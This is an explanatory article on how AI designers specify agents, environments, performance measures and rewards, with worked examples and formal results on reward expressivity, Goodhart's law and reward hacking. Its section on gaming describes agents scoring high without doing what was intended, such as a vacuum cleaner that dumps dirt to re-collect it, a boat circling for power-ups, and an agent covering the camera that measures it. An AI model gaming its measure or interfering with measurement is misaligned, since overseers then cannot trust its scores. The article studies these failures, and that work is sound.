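# Performance measures and the boundary between agent and environment in specifying AI objectives

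## What an agent, an environment and a performance measure are

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is whatever selects the actions of a system. Its *environment* is everything outside the agent, though in practice designers describe only the part that affects what the agent perceives or is affected by its actions. A *performance measure* is the designer's standard of success. Anyone who builds an AI system to do a job decides all three, if only by default.

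Much of the vocabulary goes back to Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* (1995), a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, now in its fourth edition. The rest comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback on what it does. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), also a textbook chapter, is a standard statement of the reinforcement learning version. Both chapters describe an agent acting step by step in a world it does not fully control, but they put the standard of success in different places.

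### Percepts, actions and the agent function

Russell and Norvig use the word "agent" for anything that one can think of as having sensors, which tell it about its environment, and actuators, with which it acts on that environment. A robot senses with cameras and acts with motors. A program takes in keystrokes, files and network packets, and outputs text, files and packets. A *percept* is what the sensors deliver at one instant, and the *percept sequence* is the complete history of percepts so far. An *action* is what the agent does in response. The choice of action can depend on the whole percept sequence and on knowledge the designer built in, but not on anything the agent hasn't perceived.

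Their small example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. At every step the cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple rule is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

That rule fixes an *agent function*, a mapping from every possible percept sequence to an action. An observer could in principle write the function out as a table by trying every sequence on the agent and noting what it does. The table would have 4 rows for sequences of length one, 16 for length two, and about 1.4 million in all for a life of ten steps. The *agent program* is what runs, and for the cleaner it takes three lines. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* makes the same comparison for a car with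 a single camera. The table for one hour of driving would need more than 10 to the power of 600 billion rows, while the observable universe holds fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody therefore builds serious agents as tables, but the function still matters because it is all that an outside judge can go by. Two programs that work in completely different ways will earn the same score if they act alike in the same circumstances.

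This definition of an agent is a tool for analysis and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. A pocket calculator satisfies it, with keystrokes as percepts and displayed digits as actions, but thinking of a calculator that way explains very little about it.

### Rational agents

The cleaner's actions take its environment through a sequence of states, and the performance measure scores that sequence. It scores what happens to the floor and not the agent's opinion of its own work, since an agent that marked itself could simply award full marks. A *rational agent* is then one that, for each possible percept sequence, selects an action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given the evidence in the sequence and whatever knowledge the designer built in. By this definition, what is rational at any moment depends on four things:

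- the performance measure;
- the agent's prior knowledge of the environment;
- the actions open to it;
- its percept sequence to date.

Changing one of these can change whether the same program is rational. Suppose the designer awards one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. Clean squares stay clean, sucking always works, and the cleaner knows the layout but not where the dirt is. The simple rule is then rational, because no other agent has a higher expected score. If the designer also deducts a point for every move, the rule is no longer rational. Once both squares are clean, the cleaner keeps moving between them and earns one point a step, when it could earn two by standing still. If clean squares can get dirty again, standing still forever isn't rational either, and a rational cleaner checks the squares from time to time.

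The expected score of an action is the sum of the scores of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a driver who cares only about journey time can take the motorway or the back roads. The motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days in ten and 60 minutes on the other, an average of 24, and the back roads always take 30. The motorway is therefore the rational choice every morning, including the mornings when it turns out to take half an hour longer than the back roads.

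Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a man who crosses the empty Champs-Élysées to greet a friend and dies when a cargo door falls on him from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational, because such crossings nearly always succeed and he could perceive no warning. They add that a pedestrian with a radar for falling doors would be more successful but no more rational. They define rationality this way because no designer could build an agent to a specification that demanded the best action in hindsight.

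Rationality includes gathering information and learning from it, because both can raise the expected score. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking is irrational even if their percept sequence contains no lorry. Crossing blind carries a high risk, and they could have raised their expected score by looking first. The definition takes the performance measure as given, so an agent can be fully rational and still do something its designer hates if the designer scored the wrong thing.

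### The task environment: an automated taxi

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* groups the performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors under the term *task environment*, abbreviated PEAS. The task environment is the problem to which an agent is the solution, and the book advises designers to specify it as fully as possible before doing anything else.

An automated taxi is a worked example. Its performance measure covers safety, speed, legality, passenger comfort and profit, as well as keeping fuel use, wear and annoyance to other drivers low. Its environment includes roads from rural lanes to 12-lane freeways, other traffic, pedestrians, stray animals, police cars, potholes and passengers. Its actuators are the steering, accelerator, brake, signals and horn, plus a display or a voice for talking to the passenger. Its sensors include cameras, lidar (which measures distance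 with laser light), ultrasound, a speedometer, satellite positioning and some way for the passenger to give a destination. The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* still described such a taxi as somewhat beyond existing technology. By November 2026, the company Waymo was running driverless taxis in 15 American cities, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

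The items under "performance" conflict with each other, so somebody has to decide how many minutes a smoother ride is worth. The agent may not know the answer at first, because a new passenger might be late for a train or terrified of fast driving. It then has to learn part of the measure from the people it serves.

Even "safe" has to be defined more precisely before it can serve as a performance measure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) examines the California Public Utilities Commission's figures on Waymo's taxis for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo reported 201 collisions, down from 291 the quarter before. Over the same period, its cars drove 18 percent more miles but gave 3 percent fewer rides, because they spent more time driving empty. Collisions therefore fell by about 29 percent per ride and about 41 percent per mile. Both rates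 improved, but a designer choosing between them would be deciding whether empty driving helps the score.

### The reinforcement-learning version

Sutton and Barto describe the interaction between agent and environment as a loop that runs in time steps, t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the *reward* Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The loop produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on. The agent tries to maximise the reward it collects over time.

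A single function describes how the environment responds:

p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ = s′, Rₜ = r | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a}

Here s is the state before the action, a is the action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward that comes with it. The function gives the probability of that next state and reward occurring together, and for any given s and a these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′ and r. A loop like this with finitely many states, actions and rewards is a finite *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

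One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low, and it can search, wait for someone to bring a can or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the charge lasts with probability β and the robot collects some cans. Otherwise the battery dies, and the reward is −3 because someone has to rescue the robot. The −3 is a human judgement that a stranded robot is as bad as three cans are good, and p includes this judgement along with the facts about the battery.

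A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. It has the same role as Russell and Norvig's agent function, but takes the state as input instead of the percept sequence. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) let the agent's choice depend on the entire history of observations, rewards and actions instead of just the current state.

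What the agent maximises is the expected *return*. For a task with a natural end, such as a game, the return can be the plain sum of the rewards. For a task without one, that sum could be infinite, so Sutton and Barto give later rewards less weight:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t, and γ (gamma) is the *discount rate*, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Suppose the rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2, after which the task ends. Without discounting, they add up to 12. With γ = 0.5, the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

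The discount rate can change what the agent has reason to do. In one of the exercises, a maze robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand have the same return, so the robot has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the ten-step escape has a return of about 0.39 and the slower one has a return of almost 0.

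This approach rests on what Sutton and Barto call the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions. For the taxi, it would mean combining safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit into one number, and someone would have to decide how to trade them off against each other.

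### An outside judge or an incoming number

In Russell and Norvig's scheme, outside observers set the performance measure and apply it to the agent's behaviour, and the agent's program need not contain it. The vacuum cleaner's three-line program refers to dirt and squares but never to points. California's regulators are in roughly the same position as those observers with Waymo. In November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after two incidents, including one in which three cars drove into a construction zone, according to the Bulgarian daily СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). The department could apply its idea of public safety whether or not the cars' software contained anything like it.

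A reward, by contrast, reaches the agent.

| | Performance measure | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A score for a sequence of environment states | A number at each time step |
| Where it sits | With the designer, the users or another outside judge | In the signal from the environment to the agent |
| What the agent receives | Possibly nothing | The number, at every step |
| What the agent needs inside | Behaviour that scores well; no statement of the measure | Some way of raising the total over time |
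| For the taxi | A regulator's count of collisions | A tip, or a penalty for braking hard |

The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives a learning agent a *critic*, a component that compares results with a fixed performance standard and sends the assessment to the component that learns. The agent needs the standard because percepts alone don't show whether a result is good. A chess program, for example, can register a checkmate without anything to mark it as good. If the taxi throws its passengers about and they leave no tip, the standard makes the missing tip count as a loss. In effect, the standard picks out part of the incoming percept as reward. The reward then conveys an outside measure to the learner, but may do so incompletely. A tip reflects how the passenger felt, but carries no information about a cyclist whom the taxi nearly hit.

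An agent can also have an internal version of the performance measure, which Russell and Norvig call a *utility function*. An agent that maximises its utility function will be rational by the external performance measure, provided that the two agree.

Legg and Hutter consider several ways to give an agent a goal. A designer can build it in, but they object that this ties each agent to one goal. A designer can also explain it in words, but they thought this assumed too much of agents in general, since it fails with dogs and cats. Language models have since made it routine. They settle on a reward signal because it assumes the least. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to get reward, but what it has to do to get reward can be almost anything. They acknowledge that a universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, so the most accurate model would add a separate goal system that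 interprets the state of the environment and issues the reward. For convenience, they treat this system as part of the environment.

A designer therefore has to choose the measure, which means deciding which sequences of states count as success, over what period, and how to trade off one goal against another. The designer also has to decide whether the taxi's brakes, cameras and trip log belong to the agent or the environment. The usual rule is that anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. Finally, the designer has to decide how to convey the measure to the agent, whether through its program, through instructions in words or through a *reward process*, the sensors, code and people that turn events in the world into a number. These decisions depend on one another. If the taxi's reward comes from a log of completed trips, and the software that chooses the taxi's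 actions can also write to that log, then the designer has also made a decision about the boundary, perhaps without noticing.

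## Writing the performance measure

The designer of a performance measure has to decide whether to score results or conduct, whether to score a lasting state of the world or single events, what period to add up the score over, and how much of one aim to give up for another. Each decision can change which behaviour scores highest.

### Results or conduct

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want to happen in the environment rather than how they think the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto similarly advise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that designers use the reward to convey what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it.

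In their chess example, a program should get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw or any position before the end of the game. A designer who knows chess might want to add points for taking the opponent's pieces, since strong players usually take pieces on the way to winning. The program may then learn to take pieces even when this loses the game. If each piece is worth 0.2, losing after taking twelve pieces scores 1.4, while winning after taking one scores 1.2.

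Sutton and Barto would put the designer's knowledge of chess into the program's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each position is. The program can correct mistakes in either through experience, but it can't correct a mistake in the reward, because the reward is what it learns from.

People sometimes care about conduct for its own sake. A passenger may want the taxi to stop at a red light even when the junction is empty. Penalizing the taxi for crossing on red doesn't break the rule, because the crossing is itself part of the sequence of states that the measure scores. The rule is against scoring conduct as a stand-in for a result.

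### States or events

The amount of dirt a vacuum cleaner picks up in a shift measures how often the cleaner performs a useful action, even though it looks like a measure of the result. Russell and Norvig point out that a rational cleaner can maximise this amount by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Suppose the cleaner in the two-square world can move, suck, dump or do nothing. Each square starts with one unit of dirt, the cleaner starts on square A, and its life lasts 1,000 steps. One suck picks up one unit and one dump drops one unit. Now compare two cleaners:

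- The *tidy* cleaner sucks at A, moves to B, sucks at B and then does nothing.
- The *churning* cleaner takes the same three steps and then alternates between dumping and sucking at B until the end.

If the designer counts units sucked up, the tidy cleaner scores 2. The churning cleaner sucks at every odd step from 1 to 999, so it scores 500. No cleaner can score more, because once the original dirt is gone, a cleaner must dump dirt before each suck.

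Under the earlier measure of one point per clean square at each step, the tidy cleaner earns 1 point after step 1, 1 after step 2 and 2 after each of the remaining 998 steps, for a total of 1,998. The churning cleaner also earns 4 points over the first three steps. From step 4 to step 1,000, it dumps on 499 even-numbered steps, leaving one clean square each time, and sucks on 498 odd-numbered steps, leaving two. Its total is 4 + 499 + 996 = 1,499.

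| | Units sucked up | One point per clean square after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy cleaner | 2 | 1,998 |
| Churning cleaner | 500 | 1,499 |

A designer could try to fix the dirt count by deducting a point for each dump. The churning cleaner dumps 499 times, so it would score only 1, and the tidy cleaner would win. But the deduction only penalizes the trick the designer has thought of. In a footnote to the 1995 edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe a cleaner that brings in a load of dirt every morning and quickly cleans it up. It never has to dump what it collects, so the deduction wouldn't lower its score. The clean-floor measure gives this cleaner no advantage.

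According to the same footnote, it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh dirt. A scale in the cleaner's bag can weigh the dirt, but scoring the floor requires observing both squares after every step. If a camera does this and the cleaner can cover it, the designer also has to account for the cleaner interfering with the measurement.

### The period

A designer who measures dirt collected in the first hour of the day favours cleaners that start fast, even if they do nothing for the rest of the shift. Russell and Norvig therefore recommend measuring over the long run, whether that is a shift or a lifetime. Measuring only at the end is no better. If the designer inspected the two squares once, after step 1,000, a cleaner could sit still for 997 steps, clean both squares in the last three, and get the same score as one that kept them clean throughout.

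A total score over the whole period still doesn't show how the good and bad moments are spread. A floor that alternates between one and two clean squares earns 1,500 points over 1,000 steps, and so does a floor with two clean squares for the first 500 steps and one for the rest. Russell and Norvig compare this to choosing between a safe but humdrum life and a reckless one of highs and lows, and leave the answer to the reader. A designer who cares about the difference has to include it in the measure.

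In reinforcement learning, the reward has to suit the period over which it is added up. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a cart that moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can treat each attempt as a separate episode and give a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, or treat balancing as one endless task and give −1 for each fall, with future rewards discounted. In both cases, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible. But if the designer uses separate episodes, gives −1 for a fall and doesn't discount, every attempt that ends in a fall has a return of −1, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the fall from step ten to step ten thousand.

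The maze robot had the same problem when it got a reward of 1 for escaping, with no discounting. Sutton and Barto note that designers often give such a robot −1 for every step before it escapes, so that escaping sooner earns a higher return. The sign of the reward matters here, because if the designer added 2 to every reward, the robot would earn 1 for each step inside and would do best never to leave. In a task that goes on forever, adding the same constant to every reward wouldn't change how policies rank, because they would all gain the same amount.

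### Conflicting aims

A performance measure with several aims must specify how much each is worth relative to the others. In the vacuum world, cleaning square B at step 3 is worth 998 points, one for each remaining step. If the designer also subtracts 1,000 points for the noise of crossing the room, a rational cleaner will never clean B. This is not obvious from the number 1,000 alone. One way to check a penalty is to work out what the agent would give up to avoid it.

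People have no ready price for many things. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Michael Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Leaving the wall out of the measure effectively sets the price of a scuff at zero, since an agent that maximises the measure will then ignore scuffs.

The designer can also limit the number of late arrivals instead of putting a price on them, and ask for the highest profit within that limit. A limit may be easier to agree on, but it is difficult to express as a reward.

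### The designer's measure and the agent's reward

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that designers should often give an agent a reward that differs from the performance measure. They call the measure by which the designer judges the agent the *objective reward*, and the reward the agent maximises the *internal reward*. Their argument concerns *bounded* agents, which limits on planning, memory or their model of the world keep from finding the best behaviour.

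Their first experiment uses a simulated bird in a 3-by-3 grid of dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird learns a model of the grid and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The next worm can be up to eight steps away, so a bird that plans fewer steps sometimes sees no reward in any direction and moves at random.

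Sorg and colleagues add a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently from its current position. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. They then search for the mix of worm reward and bonus that leads the bird to eat the most worms. At intermediate planning depths the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan or one that planned eight or more steps ahead.

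In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about one every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, and with it the bird ate one worm every 13 steps. An unbounded bird, which kept track of where it had already looked, ate one every 9.

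Although the bonus seems to break Sutton and Barto's rule, because it is entirely about how to look for worms, the designer's measure never changed. Sorg and colleagues counted worms throughout and chose the bonus because it increased the count. Abel and colleagues explain that a reward can define a task and can also help the agent learn it. Sutton and Barto's rule applies fully to a reward that defines the task. A reward meant to help the agent learn is worth using if it improves the results under that definition.

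These simulations were small, and four of them used grid worlds that Sorg and colleagues designed. The researchers also conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a separate internal reward. If so, a designer who gives an agent more memory or a longer planning horizon should check whether its existing internal reward still helps.

### Which measures a reward can express

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis implies that a designer can express any goal as rewards whose total the agent maximises. Abel and colleagues examined this for *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the latest step. They let the designer define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind of definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

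Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a left and a right door. Alice wants it to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, but doesn't care which door it uses in which room. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both doors optimal in each room. Using the left door in both rooms is then optimal too, even though Alice doesn't want that. The same problem arises if Alice wants a robot on a grid to pick any direction and always move that way.

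Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a reward for a task or report that none exists. Alice needs to know which environment Bob will work in, because the algorithms require a full description of it, and because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

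Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. They prove that a Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
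- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ, a number from 0 to 1 that can vary with the step.

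The first four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for describing preferences by an expected value. Together with the fifth, they make the value u of a history break up step by step:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the first step and γ(t) is its discount. The two-room robot violates the fifth condition because Alice's preference in the second room depends on the first door. She prefers the right door after a left door and the left door after a right door, and multiplying by γ can shrink a preference but can't reverse it.

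Without the fifth condition, a reward still exists if it can depend on the whole history. The designer can set the reward for each step to how much that step changes the value of the history so far, but this requires storing the whole history. It often takes less memory to add the relevant fact to the state instead. If the robot's state includes which door it used last, an ordinary Markov reward can express Alice's task.

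Limits are harder to accommodate. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest profit with an average of no more than one late arrival a day. Plan A earns $50 a day with 0.5 late arrivals, and plan B earns $100 with 1.5. Only A meets the limit, so the company prefers it. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi runs or stays in the garage, earning nothing and causing no late arrivals. Plan A now averages $25 a day with 0.25 late arrivals, and plan B averages $50 with 0.75. Both meet the limit, so the company prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and also show that such limits can violate continuity.

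Aversion to risk can also make the right choice depend on an earlier event, which the state then has to record. In one example, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what luck gave it, so that the total is always 1. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks that have several objectives or are sensitive to risk.

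Completeness is also a substantial assumption. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that it excludes goals that treat happiness and justice as incomparable. They conclude that designers should know what they give up by writing a reward, not that they should stop using rewards.

The hypothesis is therefore true of exactly the goals that meet the five conditions. Both vacuum measures, "one unit sucked up" and "one point per clean square", meet the conditions and are equally easy to write as Markov rewards, so being able to write a measure as a reward is no evidence that it is the right measure.

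### Gaming

*Reward hacking* is getting high reward without doing what the designer intended. It is called *gaming* when the agent scores well by the measure as written, without tampering with the sensors or code that produce the score. The churning cleaner games the dirt count. In a well-known case from a racing game, a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, R₁, with a *proxy*, R₂, which the agent maximises in its place. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

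J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such policies exist, the two reward functions are *unhackable*. For the vacuum, let the true reward be the clean-floor measure and the proxy the dirt count. Switching from the tidy policy to the churning one raises the proxy from 2 to 500 and lowers the true score from 1,998 to 1,499, so these reward functions are hackable. The definition covers any way of getting a high score, including interfering with the sensors, but gaming is the simplest case.

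A proxy can omit part of the true objective and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never scores one set of rooms higher than another that is worth more to the owner. But a proxy that rewards only the attic scores cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

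Rounding off the values can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The true values and the proxy are then an unhackable pair. But a small change in what the owner wants can make the same proxy unsafe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy ranks cleaning the two rooms higher.

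These examples assume that the robot definitely cleans a room or definitely doesn't. If it can randomise, even the first proxy fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has a proxy score and a true score of 0.6. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen for certain, its proxy score falls to 0.5 but its true score rises to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When the set includes all randomised policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

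J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states s and actions a, of the reward R(s, a) times F(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Each policy is a point in a space whose coordinates are these counts, and each reward is a constant slope over that space. If two slopes point in different directions, some direction goes up one and down the other. Randomised policies fill a solid region of the space, so some policies have room to change in that direction. Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because these also fill a solid region.

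With a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, there are gaps between the points. Skalse and colleagues prove that, as long as the policies differ in their visit counts, every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant, but this does not guarantee that a useful one can be found.

Skalse and colleagues think the definition may be too strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, although training is unlikely to find that policy. A proxy can therefore be hackable without ever being gamed. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

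Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. For example, tips might correlate with good driving among today's taxi drivers. A taxi trained on tips has hacked its reward if it drives worse than those drivers, but not if it merely drives less than perfectly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition is probably closer to what a designer who already has an acceptable system wants to know.

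### Goodhart's law

The general observation behind these definitions is older. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise:

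- *Regressional*: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. A basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players who aren't the best players.
- *Extremal*: the correlation holds in the ordinary range and breaks outside it. Among cleaners that never dump, collecting more dirt means a cleaner floor, but the highest counts come from churning.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal have a common cause, so raising one does nothing for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers from a language model. If informative answers tend to be longer, a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.
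- *Adversarial*: someone manipulates the measure on purpose, as when universities reject their most qualified applicants in order to look selective.

The damage a flawed measure does depends partly on how large its errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If huge gaps are not too rare, the highest scores may come mostly from error.

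This suggests stopping before the agent has pushed the measure that far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a stopping rule based on how far apart the proxy and the true reward could be. The rule prevented any fall in true reward in all of the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule has to allow for the worst case.

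### An agent that is unsure of the measure

All this supports the objection that no written measure is adequate. Even the clean-floor measure omits the cat asleep on square B. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that any reward for a narrow task will be hackable when considered as a proxy for everything people value. The designer must therefore either write down all of those values or rely on something besides maximising a reward. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment.

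Stuart Russell, the textbook's co-author, argues instead that the mistake is to build an agent that is certain of its objective. In his view, the agent should assume that people know the objective better than it does, and use what they say and do as evidence about it.

The vacuum example shows why this changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose the cleaner thinks its owner is equally likely to want the dirt count or the clean-floor measure, and that a point is worth the same on both. Being tidy has an expected score of (2 + 1,998)/2 = 1,000, and churning has (500 + 1,499)/2 = 999.5. If the cleaner can ask first, it will score 500 or 1,998 depending on the answer, an average of 1,249, so it has a good reason to ask before doing anything. A cleaner that is certain its owner wants the dirt count has no reason to ask and will start churning.

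The reply means the designer no longer has to write down the one correct measure, but does have to supply a range of candidates that includes it and a rule for how people's answers and behaviour count as evidence. If both of the cleaner's candidate measures ignore the cat, for example, asking which one is right won't protect the cat.

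## Choosing where the agent ends and the environment begins

A performance measure scores what happens in the environment, so the designer also has to decide what the environment includes. An automated taxi's environment clearly includes the road, but it is less obvious whether it includes the taxi's own brakes.

### The limit of control

Sutton and Barto's rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. By this rule, a taxi's brakes are part of the environment. The agent's action is the order to brake, and the software that selects the taxi's actions can order full braking at any time. How quickly the car then slows is the environment's response, because it depends on the brake pads and the road.

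A robot's motors, joints and sensors usually fall outside the agent, as do the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal. For example, an agent can use the picture from a camera but can't decide what the picture will show. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) treats the camera as a part of the environment that the designer chooses, so fitting a sharper one gives the same agent a new environment.

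Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot shows how small an agent can be. The robot has sensors for detecting cans, an arm, a gripper, a bin and software that steers it around the office. The reinforcement-learning agent only chooses between searching, waiting and recharging, based on the battery's charge. The rest of the robot, including the steering software, is part of the agent's environment.

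The battery is also part of the environment. The agent drains it by searching and fills it by going home, but can't set the charge directly. Suppose β, the chance that a low battery survives a search, is 0.8. A search finds two cans, for a reward of 2, unless the battery dies, which gives a reward of −3. The average reward for searching on a low battery is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1. If a technician fits a better battery that raises β to 0.9, the environment changes but the agent doesn't, and the average reward for the same search rises to 1.5.

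The rule depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. The battery would be outside the agent even if the agent knew β exactly. Sutton and Barto compare this to a Rubik's cube, which someone can understand completely and still be unable to solve. An agent may also know exactly how its reward is computed, but the computation stays outside the agent because it defines the agent's task.

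### Where a driver ends

Sutton and Barto set their readers an exercise about someone driving a car. The driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free, and leave the answer to the reader. Each choice requires different information and leaves the designer trusting different machinery to carry out the action:

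| Actions | States the agent needs | What the designer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle twitches | Position of the limbs, speed of the car, view of the road | The nerves |
| Pedal and wheel movements | Speed, position in the lane, traffic ahead | The nerves and limbs, or the motors that replace them |
| Tyre torques | Wheel speeds, grip, the car's motion, traffic ahead | The limbs or motors, engine, brakes and steering |
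| Destinations | Time, fuel, which passengers are waiting where | All of the above, and the skill of whoever or whatever drives |

If a car's brakes pull to the left, an agent that chooses pedal and wheel movements can learn to steer against the pull, because the brakes are part of its environment. An agent whose actions are tyre torques needs brakes that deliver exactly the torque it chose. If they don't, the agent lacks absolute control over the torque, so by the rule the torque isn't its action.

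Moving the boundary inwards means trusting less machinery, but it gives the agent more to learn. An agent that chooses muscle movements ten times a second makes 18,000 choices in a half-hour drive, while one that chooses only the destination makes one. If the car arrives late, the agent choosing muscle movements has to work out which of its 18,000 choices caused the delay. It also has to learn to use its legs before it can learn to drive.

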